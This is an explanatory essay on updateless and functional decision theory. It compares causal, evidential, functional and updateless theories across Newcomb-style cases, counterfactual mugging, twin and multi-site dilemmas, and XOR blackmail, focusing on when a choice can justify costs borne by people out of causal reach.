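# Decisions that impose costs on people the decider cannot causally affect: updateless choice and precommitment

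## Choosing policies instead of acts: the background

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation an agent might face. The best policy to have may require an act that does no good when the situation arises. For example, a hypothetical shipping company never pays ransoms, because pirates who expect no ransom leave its ships alone. One band misjudges the company and seizes a ship. The company is about to close, and nobody else will ever learn its answer, so refusing can no longer deter anyone. The policy still requires the company to refuse, and the sailors on board will suffer for it. The company can affect what happens to the sailors, but the pirates' decision to attack, which the policy was meant to prevent, is already in the past.

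Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. The standard theories assess acts, given everything the agent knows when it acts. Newer theories have the agent follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation, or consider everything its choice determines through copies of itself and through others who predict it. In the usual test cases, only the agent's own money or life is at stake, but someone else can also bear the loss. That person may be out of causal reach, meaning that nothing the agent does now can affect them, because they are far away, in the past, or in another branch (one of the ways things could have gone, such as a coin landing heads). Or the person who suffers may be close at hand, like the sailors, while whatever they suffer for is out of reach. Whether to accept what a theory recommends in these cases is partly a question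 about rational choice and partly one about what people may do to each other.

### Newcomb's problem

The theories differ most plainly in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor (an agent that forecasts the decider's choice and acts on the forecast) has put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B. Her forecasts in similar cases have been right 99% of the time, and she has already left. Dollars stand for whatever the agent values.

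Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The agent can no longer affect whether box B is full. If p is the probability that it is full, taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both. The predictor will nearly always have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

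Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value on the supposition that she performs it. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B, and she would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

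Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, gives the same answer for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. A predictor who is right 99% of the time must have an accurate model of how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. So when the agent asks what follows if her procedure yields "box B only", she supposes that the predictor's model yielded it too and that the million is very probably in the box. They call this link subjunctive dependence. Where no chain of causes carries it, it is a case of acausal dependence, which is a link between the agent's choice and a distant fact that does not run through the choice's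 effects.

A second case, the smoking lesion problem, shows how FDT differs from EDT. An imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also causes a fatal cancer, which 99% of people with the lesion get, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless. In the standard formulation, a follower of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so its presence doesn't depend on what that reasoning concludes. Under FDT, a correlation matters to the choice only when the correlated fact depends on the output of the agent's own decision procedure.

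Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it has since observed. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and a follower of UDT takes only box B. The two differ when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. On seeing both full, followers of CDT take everything, and so do followers of EDT, because they can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 would give them no further evidence that it is there. Followers of FDT and UDT leave the $1,000.

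Given what the agent can see, leaving the $1,000 loses it $1,000. The case for leaving it comes from comparing policies. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 if box B is full, and to take both boxes if it is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes either way can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) express the contrast in three formulas in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Here o is what the agent has observed, d is an act, π is a policy and U is the resulting utility. Writing do(d) means imagining that the act is set from outside, cut off from whatever would normally have produced it.

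- CDT: maximise E[U | do(d), o]
- EDT: maximise E[U | d, o]
- FDT: maximise E[U | do(π)]

The observation o no longer appears in the last line, so the agent does not condition on what it has observed when deciding what to do. MacDermott and colleagues call this updatelessness.

### The updateless rule

Written for policies, the rule needs one sum:

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), taken over all worlds w.

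P(w) is the probability of world w from the prior standpoint, the state of knowledge from which an updateless agent compares policies. How far back that standpoint should lie is disputed. U(w, π) is the utility of how w turns out if the agent has policy π, including whatever predictors in w do because they expect π. The agent calculates V for every available policy, picks the one with the highest V, and only then looks at its actual situation to find the act that the policy assigns to it.

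McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a more exact version, in which the agent is an algorithm and a policy is a function f from inputs to outputs. The value of f is the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all possible histories E of the worlds the algorithm cares about, where M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the algorithm implemented f. M has to cover uncertainty about logic as well as about the world, because the algorithm may not be able to compute exactly how a predictor would respond to f. Nobody has a full account of how to assign such probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, examined two attempts to formalise UDT and found neither satisfactory.

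An agent that follows this rule still uses its evidence, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. In most situations, the best policy assigns to each observation the act that an ordinary Bayesian would choose after updating on it. This holds whenever the outcome in each world depends only on what the agent does in the situation it meets there. The sum then splits into separate parts, one for each possible observation, and the agent can maximise each part on its own. Updating only divides each part by the probability of its observation, so the same act remains best.

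Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red and earns a score for accuracy. The best policy according to the prior is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also the Bayesian answer.

The sum stops splitting when someone in one branch acts on what the agent would do in another.

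### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the simplest case of that kind. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict people's decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had never heard of the game before now.

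| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | gain $10,000 | lose $100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by $4,950. After the toss, the $10,000 is gone whatever you do, and paying loses $100 for certain. Nesov rules out the obvious hidden rewards for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn you a reputation. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically every parallel world, so you have no twin elsewhere collecting the $10,000.

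Followers of CDT refuse because paying causes nothing they want. Followers of EDT also refuse, because they already know the coin landed tails, and learning that they had paid would only tell them they were $100 poorer. Followers of UDT pay, because the sum V still gives the heads world its prior weight of one half even after they observe tails. Philosophers and others still disagree about whether paying is rational.

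Dai's post presents the same example as a short computer program, with heads and tails swapped. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Paying is again better by $4,950 on average, assuming that Omega's prediction is correct. In Dai's formulation, the agent may leave a world out of its calculation only if nothing in that world depends on its present output. Omega never asks the agent for anything in the branch where Omega pays, but the agent must still count that branch because Omega's prediction there depends on the agent's present output.

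The agent loses the $100 herself, and she can causally affect herself. She cannot causally affect the one who gains, who is the same agent as she would have been had the coin landed the other way.

### Binding oneself, and acting as if bound

If you had known about Omega's game beforehand, you could have arranged to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega's request for the $100. Paying is then cheaper than refusing, so a follower of CDT pays too. Such a contract is a form of precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you might not choose when the time comes. It works through ordinary causes, since the contract changes what later acts cost and the predictor can take the contract into account.

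Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the difference between precommitment and what UDT requires. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

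Once they reach the city, followers of CDT and EDT keep their money, since they have already been rescued and gain nothing by paying. They can foresee this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver very probably leaves them there. If someone offered them an enforceable contract in the desert, with a $2,000 penalty for failing to pay, they would gladly sign it. They would then reach the city and pay to avoid the penalty.

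Without the contract, no one can punish a follower of UDT for refusing to pay once she is in the city. She still pays, because she compares policies. If the driver is as good at recognising honest promises as dishonest ones, the policy of paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990. The policy of not paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000. She therefore does what she would have signed a contract to do. She can still affect the driver, who is standing next to her and receives the $1,000, but she can no longer affect the driver's earlier decision to stop and help.

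The table lists the verdicts. FDT's entry for the mugging assumes the version in which agents choose policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer this version, although most of their paper is written in terms of acts.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | box B only | box B only | box B only |
| Both boxes transparent and full | both boxes | both boxes | box B only | box B only |
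| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | keep the money | keep the money | pay | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, sharply distinguishes binding from choosing. Someone who really binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and decides nothing when the moment comes. On this view, a causal decision theorist can admit that a rational agent might end up taking one box, while denying that anyone could rationally decide to. Followers of UDT cannot appeal to this distinction, because UDT is a theory of what to decide. They have to say that paying is the right choice at the moment of payment.

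A follower of CDT who binds herself early to every useful policy can still act differently from a follower of UDT, because binding can influence only what comes after it. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the example of a Newcomb predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born. No contract the agent signs can causally influence that forecast, so a follower of CDT sees no reason to sign one.

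Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with an agent who is copied and must then choose, as must her copy, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent can rewrite her own decision procedure before the copying. Under CDT, she should make herself cooperate, since the change will carry over to the copy and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she misses this chance and gets another just after the copying, she should leave herself as she is under CDT, because rewriting herself would not change the copy. Her preferences and the game are the same at both times. A follower of UDT cooperates either way, because she treats her choice and the copy's as one output of one procedure.

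That result depends on both ideas that Soares and Fallenstein find in UDT. The first is choosing a policy before taking one's observations into account. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent who added only this idea to CDT would leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, because the predictor there responds to her policy. To cooperate with a copy, she also needs the second idea, which UDT shares with FDT, that identical procedures give identical outputs.

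Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment to updateless choice. Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes if they had warning, but binding takes foresight and often some expense. They reason that if being bound is worth paying for, an agent who predictably behaves as if bound gets the same advantage without the foresight or expense. This requires the agent to judge her act from a moment other than the present one. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that standard decision theory instead requires agents to privilege the perspective they have at the time of decision.

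### Where the theories came from

Moral philosophers reached part of this idea before decision theorists did. In *Morals by Agreement*, as MacIntosh outlines it in *Two Gauthiers?*, David Gauthier argued that it is in one's interest to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, and that once one has rationally acquired the disposition, acting on it is rational too. Gauthier later changed his mind about how far this goes. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he assesses ways of deliberating by how well one's life goes if one follows them, and Soares and Fallenstein count the paper as a forerunner of policy selection. But MacIntosh (2022) lists a principle from the paper that separates Gauthier from UDT: it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. By that test the hitchhiker should pay, since without the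 intention she would have died in the desert. But the person facing Omega should keep her $100 after the coin lands tails, because without the intention to pay she would have been $100 better off.

Meacham's 2010 paper in *Philosophical Studies* came out of a debate about infinity. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described a case in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many ever smaller slices. Each slice is worth eating, whatever she does about the rest. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility, but if she eats infinitely many slices she must leave Eden and loses 10. If she decides on each slice separately, she eats them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that nothing was wrong with standard decision theory and that Eve merely lacked the ability to bind herself. Meacham replied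 that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and that her success there does not justify a theory that leads the original Eve to disaster.

Meacham constructed a theory to show that one could do better. It scores each complete strategy by the agent's initial credences and utilities, and has the agent perform the act that the best strategy specifies. The agent needs no willpower or earlier commitment. This calculation is the same as the updateless sum, except for the choice of starting point.

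Dai arrived at UDT independently, in posts on the discussion site LessWrong. In the first, published in August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle, the agent chose the best single output for the input it had received. Dai later found what seemed to be a case where outputs chosen this way didn't add up to the best overall strategy, and revised the theory so that the agent chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister's formula above is the revised version. Yudkowsky was working on a related theory, timeless decision theory, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarises as choosing as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. That idea became the core of FDT in his 2017 paper with Soares. An earlier version came from Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley. A comment under Nesov's post quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher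 Kenny Easwaran that von Korff had proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and sticking to the plan.

### The puzzle about other people

In all of the money cases, the agent who pays also collects in some branch or at some time. A constructed variant of the mugging puts the loss on a stranger instead. Omega tosses a fair coin and, on tails, offers the agent $100 as a gift. On heads, it would have taken $10,000 from the stranger if it predicted that the agent would accept the gift on tails. The coin has landed tails. If the agent cares about the stranger's money as much as her own, the policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950, and declining is worth $0. Under the updateless rule, she should decline the gift to spare the stranger.

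In the ransom case, the agent could causally affect the victims. Here the agent cannot affect the stranger, and it is hard to see how she is harmed at all. The coin landed tails, so Omega took nothing from her, whether or not the agent accepts the $100. Imposing a cost on someone ordinarily means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an act seems able to do that only through its effects. Yet the updateless calculation counts the stranger's loss of $10,000, at half weight, against accepting the $100.

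## Working out who pays and whether the choice really reaches them

In the case of the gift, the stranger's $10,000 counts against accepting because what Omega does on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. Other cases have different links between a choice and people the agent can't causally affect, and the kind of link determines who can lose by the choice and who gains from their loss. Sometimes the link is false, meaning that the choice is a sign of how those people are faring but their welfare doesn't depend on it. Hurting someone for their sake then achieves nothing.

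### Four routes to people out of reach

An agent may share her way of deciding with someone elsewhere. If a copy of her on another planet faces the same choice, it will choose as she does, and its act will causally affect the people around it. The copy and those people may gain or lose as a result, but she cannot causally affect any of them.

A predictor may already have acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. In an invented version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor sent medicine to a hospital last week if and only if she expected the agent to leave $1,000 lying on a table today. Leaving the money costs the agent $1,000. The agent cannot causally affect the patients, because the hospital treated them or turned them away last week.

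The people affected may also belong to a branch that did not occur, as in counterfactual mugging and the case of the gift. The agent cannot causally affect anyone in that branch, even if the stranger is standing next to the agent when the coin lands tails.

Finally, an agent may punish someone for a decision already made. Suppose a country has threatened to bomb the capital of any invader, and a neighbour invades anyway. Bombing the capital would harm the people who live there, but it cannot affect the decision to invade, which the threat was meant to deter.

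| Route | Out of causal reach | Within causal reach |
|---|---|---|
| A copy elsewhere | the copy, and everyone its act helps or harms | people near the agent |
| A predictor's response | the predictor's past act, and those it helped or harmed | the agent, who usually pays |
| A branch that did not occur | everyone in that branch, helped or harmed | the agent and others in the actual branch |
| Punishment for a past decision | the decision that the threat should have deterred | the people who suffer the punishment |

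The routes can overlap. In counterfactual mugging, Omega is a predictor who would have acted in another branch. A predictor may also forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent, which is a kind of copy. If the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, her act may cause the forecast. Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that a follower of CDT in this position may take only box B, provided that the simulated agent cares about the money the real one will get. A selfish simulation might not care, but an agent who wants the hospital's patients to live wants it whether or not she is the simulation. Her uncertainty can therefore bring the patients back within her causal reach.

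### Identical deciders

The copy route is easiest to see with a deterministic AI system, one that always produces the same output from the same inputs. Its owners make a perfect copy, move it far away and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each system can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and its only goal is to get as much money as it can for itself. They choose so close together in time that a signal sent at the speed of light when one chooses could not reach the other before it chooses too.

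A follower of CDT takes the $1,000. Suppose it starts out 99% confident that its copy will do the same. It calculates that taking the money is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and that sending the million is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Taking comes out $1,000 ahead whatever confidence it starts with. But the copy always makes the same choice, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. A system that sends the million is therefore certain to receive a million, rather than the $10,000 in the calculation.

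If each system had a whiteboard, anything the first one wrote would also appear on the second one's board. The first system could not make the boards differ, even for a reward of ten million dollars, although no signal passes between the two. This link is called subjunctive dependence, and Levinstein and Soares build FDT on it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). In *New paper* (2017), which announced an earlier version of that work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says CDT fails with twins because it considers only what an act causes and ignores the rest of the world's structure, including its logical structure.

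Not everyone agrees that this is a failure. Schwarz thinks FDT's advice in the twin case is "insane". One argument on his side is that if the program's code in fact makes both systems take the $1,000, then "if this system had sent the million, its copy would have sent one too" supposes something the code rules out, and nothing useful follows from an impossible supposition. But CDT also relies on an impossible supposition, that one system sends the million while the other keeps the $1,000. The system knows this is impossible before it decides, because it knows the two choices will match even though it doesn't yet know what they will be. A calculation that ignores this leaves out the most useful thing the system knows about its copy.

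CDT can also fail to give settled advice to someone facing a copy of herself. Schwarz's *Ah, sh, push it!* discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Reed Richter in which two people in separate rooms each have a button. If both push, each gets €10. If neither pushes, each loses €1,000. If exactly one pushes, each gets €100. Schwarz adds that the other person is an atom-for-atom copy in a duplicate room. Followers of EDT push, because pushing will get them €10 and not pushing will lose them €1,000. A follower of CDT who expects to push also expects her copy to push, so not pushing looks better because it would bring €100. But once she expects not to push, pushing looks better. The two options are equal only when she is about 92% confident that the copy will push, and at that point CDT permits either. If she then doesn't push, she and her copy, whom she cannot causally affect, each lose €1,000.

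Richter replied in a comment that an agent who knows she will push has given up CDT as her account of rational choice. Schwarz is willing to say that a rational agent can't be sure in advance what she will do here, though he grants that there is something bad about a theory that implies it doesn't matter in the end whether she pushes. Rejecting the copy route therefore has drawbacks too, including some for the copy.

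### One button at three sites

In the twin case the deciders help each other, but in the following constructed case they kill people. Three copies of one program run at three sites, too far apart for any signal to arrive in time. Each copy has a button. Pressing it kills one person at the first site, kills three at the second, and saves nine at the third who will otherwise die. Each copy knows all this and knows which site it is at, but its designers have made sure that the site cannot change its answer, so either all three press or none does. The program values every life equally, regardless of location.

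| Site | Effect of pressing there | Counted at the first site under CDT | Counted under EDT, FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one person dies | −1 | −1 |
| Second | three people die | 0 | −3 |
| Third | nine people live | 0 | +9 |
| Total | | −1 | +5 |

Under CDT, the copy at the first site takes whatever happens at the other two as fixed, so it counts a net loss of one life and refuses. Under EDT, FDT and UDT, it compares a world where all three copies press with one where none does, so it counts a net gain of five lives and presses. One person within its reach then dies, while three people beyond its reach die and nine live.

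The three people at the second site lose far more clearly than the stranger in the gift case, from whom Omega took nothing. The copy at their own site also causes their deaths in the ordinary way, by pressing its button. The copy at the first site doesn't cause those deaths, but its choice and the choice that does cause them are the same output of the same program.

Much depends on all three copies acting alike. If the program could act on knowing where it is, the best policy would be to press only at the third site, saving nine people and killing nobody. A program that fully followed CDT would do that, so it would never satisfy the condition that the copies act alike, and the minus one in the table is only the value CDT puts on a press at the first site. Anyone who uses a copy argument to ask for a sacrifice should have to explain why the deciders can't tell their situations apart and act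 differently, because if they can, the sacrifice may be unnecessary.

Real deciders are also seldom exact copies. Suppose a press at the first site makes a press at each of the other sites more likely by q, where q is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for unrelated deciders. A follower of EDT then expects −1 + q × (9 − 3) = 6q − 1, so she presses if q is above one sixth and refuses if it is below. The two links may also differ in strength. If the decider at the second site resembles her and the one at the third doesn't, the total is −1 − 3q, and pressing looks worse under EDT than under CDT. She therefore needs to know which people are near the deciders most like her, not only that such deciders exist.

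Under FDT, q reflects only dependence on a shared procedure, and nobody has a general method for measuring that dependence when deciders merely reason in similar ways.

### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld argues that weak links can still matter a lot if there are enough of them. He begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, while answering D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own money, and she gets $5 more by answering D whatever the others do. But if all twenty answer D, each gets $5, and if all answer C, each gets $38. Superrationality is Hofstadter's word for the reasoning that leads people who know they think alike to choose C.

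Oesterheld then supposes that the universe, or a multiverse, is so large that it contains vast numbers of agents who reason much as we do but have different aims. These agents can't communicate, so they can't trade. But if an agent here helps to fulfil distant agents' aims when she can do so with little sacrifice, similar agents elsewhere are more likely to do the same for hers.

In his example, an agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society that produces art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives with plenty of art and much suffering, and can relieve that suffering with little loss to her own aims. If the two reason alike, both do better when each serves the other's aims.

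The people who bear the loss in this example are easy to overlook. The first agent gives up only a little of what she wants, but people near her whom she could have helped go on suffering. She cannot causally affect the distant agents whose aims she serves, or the people whose suffering ends because the art-lover reasons as she does.

Oesterheld argues that even if 99.99% of distant agents have no link with an agent's decision, the rest may be numerous enough to matter, so he doesn't assume that distant agents closely resemble us. If her cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more of them to do so. The letter game shows how much the number of agents matters. Answering C costs her $5, and she gains $2 for each other participant who answers C. With nineteen others, C is worthwhile only if it raises each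 one's probability of choosing C by about 13 percentage points or more, because 19 × $2 × 0.13 is about $5. With a billion others, an increase of one in 400 million would be enough.

Critics object that real correlations between deciders are too weak to support this, and Oesterheld agrees that on Earth they usually are. People have other evidence about what their neighbours will do, and they learn more from it than from their own choice. He describes a player who is about to post a C when the postal worker, whose predictions are nearly flawless, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. After that, she learns almost nothing new about their answers from her own. An updateless player could still answer C, because she would ask what she would have committed to before hearing the prediction.

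A link also depends on the reasons for a choice. Oesterheld himself says that someone who cooperates because of superrationality learns nothing about people who have never heard of it or who reject it. So a person who votes because she thinks this makes similar people more likely to vote learns about the few voters who reason that way, and very little about the rest.

Some links might even be negative, so that one agent's cooperation makes another less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld shows that this can't be the general pattern in a large group. If each agent scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for not, the variance of one agent's score is at most 1/4, and the variance of the group's total can't be negative. So the average covariance between two of n agents can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), although it can be as high as 1/4. An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore can't sum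 to less than −1/4, while the highest possible sum grows with the size of the group. This limit applies only to the average, so a particular agent could still be an exception.

Multiplying a small chance by a huge number is safe only if the links between the agent's choice and those of distant agents are largely independent. Oesterheld compares it to drawing from a box of a million balls, where each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being blue. If the draws are independent, the box almost certainly holds quite a few blue balls. But the comparison doesn't help an agent who is only 1% confident that choices ever have this kind of reach, because she has a 99% chance of affecting nobody, however many distant agents there are.

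Even where the links are real and independent, a large number of distant sites multiplies expected harms as well as benefits. Suppose we extend the three-site case so that pressing kills one person here and is linked with probability q to presses at each of n distant sites. If each distant press saves m lives on average, the expected net number of lives saved is n × q × m − 1. When n × q is 10 million, the one death here hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on whether m is above or below zero. An agent who knows little about the distant sites can easily get that wrong. If m is really −3, the expected loss at those sites is 30 million lives. Weak links can be important in a large universe, but the agent would still need to know enough about the distant people to justify killing someone nearby for their benefit.

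### The termite letter

In other cases, the agent's choice appears to be linked to an outcome but isn't. Suppose an agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. The agent has now received the letter, which explains all this.

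This case is called XOR blackmail, after the logicians' term for "one or the other but not both". It adapts a case from Soares and Fallenstein in which a researcher sends such a message to a share-trading AI system that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

A follower of EDT pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying means that there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. Yet her payment has no effect on whether the house has termites. The table shows what happens under each policy when the predictor is never wrong.

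| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | letter arrives, agent loses $1,000 | no letter, agent loses nothing |
| Termites | no letter, agent loses $1,000,000 | letter arrives, agent loses $1,000,000 |

If the chance of termites is 1%, the policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and the policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The policy affects when the letter comes, but not the chance of termites. Payers get the letter when their houses are sound, and refusers get it when theirs are infested. Followers of CDT, FDT and UDT all refuse. A follower of EDT pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and anyone who knows this about her can collect $1,000 whenever a similar rumour about her house is false.

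The agent here pays with her own money, but the demand could easily harm someone else instead. In a constructed version, the predictor wants her to switch off an elderly tenant's heating for the winter, and everything else stays the same. If she follows EDT and considers this less bad than losing $1,000,000, she switches it off. Her choice causally affects the tenant, who spends the winter in the cold, but it doesn't save the house, since someone like her gets the letter only when there are no termites.

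This suggests a test for any recommendation to hurt someone for the sake of something the agent cannot causally affect. The test is whether the probability of the distant fact that is supposed to justify the harm differs between policies, when calculated before the agent has learned anything about her situation. In Newcomb's problem, box B is far more likely to be full under one policy than under the other. In the three-site case, the nine people live under one policy and die under the other. In the termite case, the probability is the same under both, so paying achieves nothing. If a predictor released termites into the houses of people she expected to refuse, the probability would depend on the policy, and the agent would have to decide how to respond to a threat.

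The test requires care about what it means to suppose that the agent has a policy. The post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* points out that an updateless version of EDT refuses to pay in the termite case but gets another case wrong. A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind gains 10 units from smoking and the other loses 1. A hunter has a list of all the robots that like smoking and will destroy each one, whether or not it smokes. A destroyed robot loses 100 units. The robots use their preferences in making choices but have no other way of finding out what those preferences are.

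Smoking doesn't put a robot on the list, so a robot that likes smoking might as well smoke. But smoking would be evidence that the robot likes it, and therefore that it is on the list, so under EDT the robots that like smoking hardly ever smoke. According to the post, choosing from an earlier standpoint doesn't help, because there is no more ignorant position from which smoking would stop being evidence. A reply beneath the post argues that the robots miscalculate, because they use their act to estimate which kind they are but then value the outcomes as only one kind would. Whichever is right, the test has to check what depends on the policy rather than what the policy would be evidence of. In FDT's notation, it compares the probability of the distant fact given do(π) for each policy π.

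### The red button

In the termite case, EDT costs an agent $1,000. A proponent of updateless choice devised a case in which a similar mistake leads to torture. Omega kidnapped you and some friends in 2014 and has woken you in 2100. It gives you a box with a red button. If you press the button, Omega will slowly torture you and your friends to death. If you don't, you can all live out fairly normal lives. Omega explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other situation, Omega would have woken you without offering the button. You and your friends can't restart humanity if it is gone.

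Humanity's fate was settled before you woke up. Omega played no part in it and decided only whether to give you the button. Pressing still looks like a way to save the world. If you press, Omega almost certainly predicted it, so humanity has almost certainly survived, whereas if you refuse, humanity is almost certainly extinct.

Assigning numbers shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose that before you know anything, survival and extinction are equally likely. Omega's prediction is wrong with probability e, whatever has happened to humanity. Survival is worth L, extinction 0, and the torture of you and your friends −1. If your policy is to press, there are four possibilities.

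| Humanity | Omega's prediction | Probability | Button? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survives | press | (1 − e)/2 | yes | L − 1 |
| survives | refuse | e/2 | no | L |
| extinct | refuse | e/2 | yes | −1 |
| extinct | press | (1 − e)/2 | no | 0 |

Naive updating keeps only the rows with a button. Their probabilities add up to one half, so each doubles when you divide by the total. Pressing is then worth (1 − e)(L − 1) + e(−1) = (1 − e)L − 1. If your policy is to refuse, you get the button when humanity survives only if Omega has made a mistake, so the same updating gives survival a probability of e and refusing is worth eL. With e at 1% and L at 1,000, pressing is worth 989 and refusing is worth 10, so an agent who reasons this way presses and lets Omega torture her and her friends.

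The updateless rule keeps all four rows. The policy of pressing is worth L/2 − (1 − e)/2 − e/2 = L/2 − 1/2. The policy of refusing is worth L/2, because humanity survives half the time and nobody is tortured. Pressing is worse by one half, however accurate Omega is and however much humanity's survival is worth. With the figures above, pressing is worth 499.5 and refusing is worth 500.

An agent who keeps the prior probabilities would still press if she gave a value of zero to every world in which she doesn't hold the button, on the ground that she isn't there to make the choice. Pressing would then be worth ((1 − e)L − 1)/2 and refusing eL/2. These are exactly half the figures from naive updating, so their order is unchanged. To see that pressing saves nobody, she has to count the worlds in which humanity survives and she never gets the button.

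Someone who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem need not press the red button to be consistent, even though in both cases the choice she would prefer to learn she had made goes with a good outcome that is already settled. The cases differ if she imagines choosing a policy beforehand. A policy of leaving the $1,000 makes it more likely that the predictor fills box B, whereas a policy of pressing the button leaves humanity's chances at one half and only changes which worlds Omega hands her the button in.

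Pressing harms you and your friends, whom you can causally affect. It helps nobody, and you cannot causally affect humanity. Under CDT you would also refuse, because pressing only causes torture. But someone who has left CDT because of the twins might suppose that all reasoning about distant people leads towards sacrifices like this one. Naive updating does recommend this sacrifice, but updateless reasoning forbids it.

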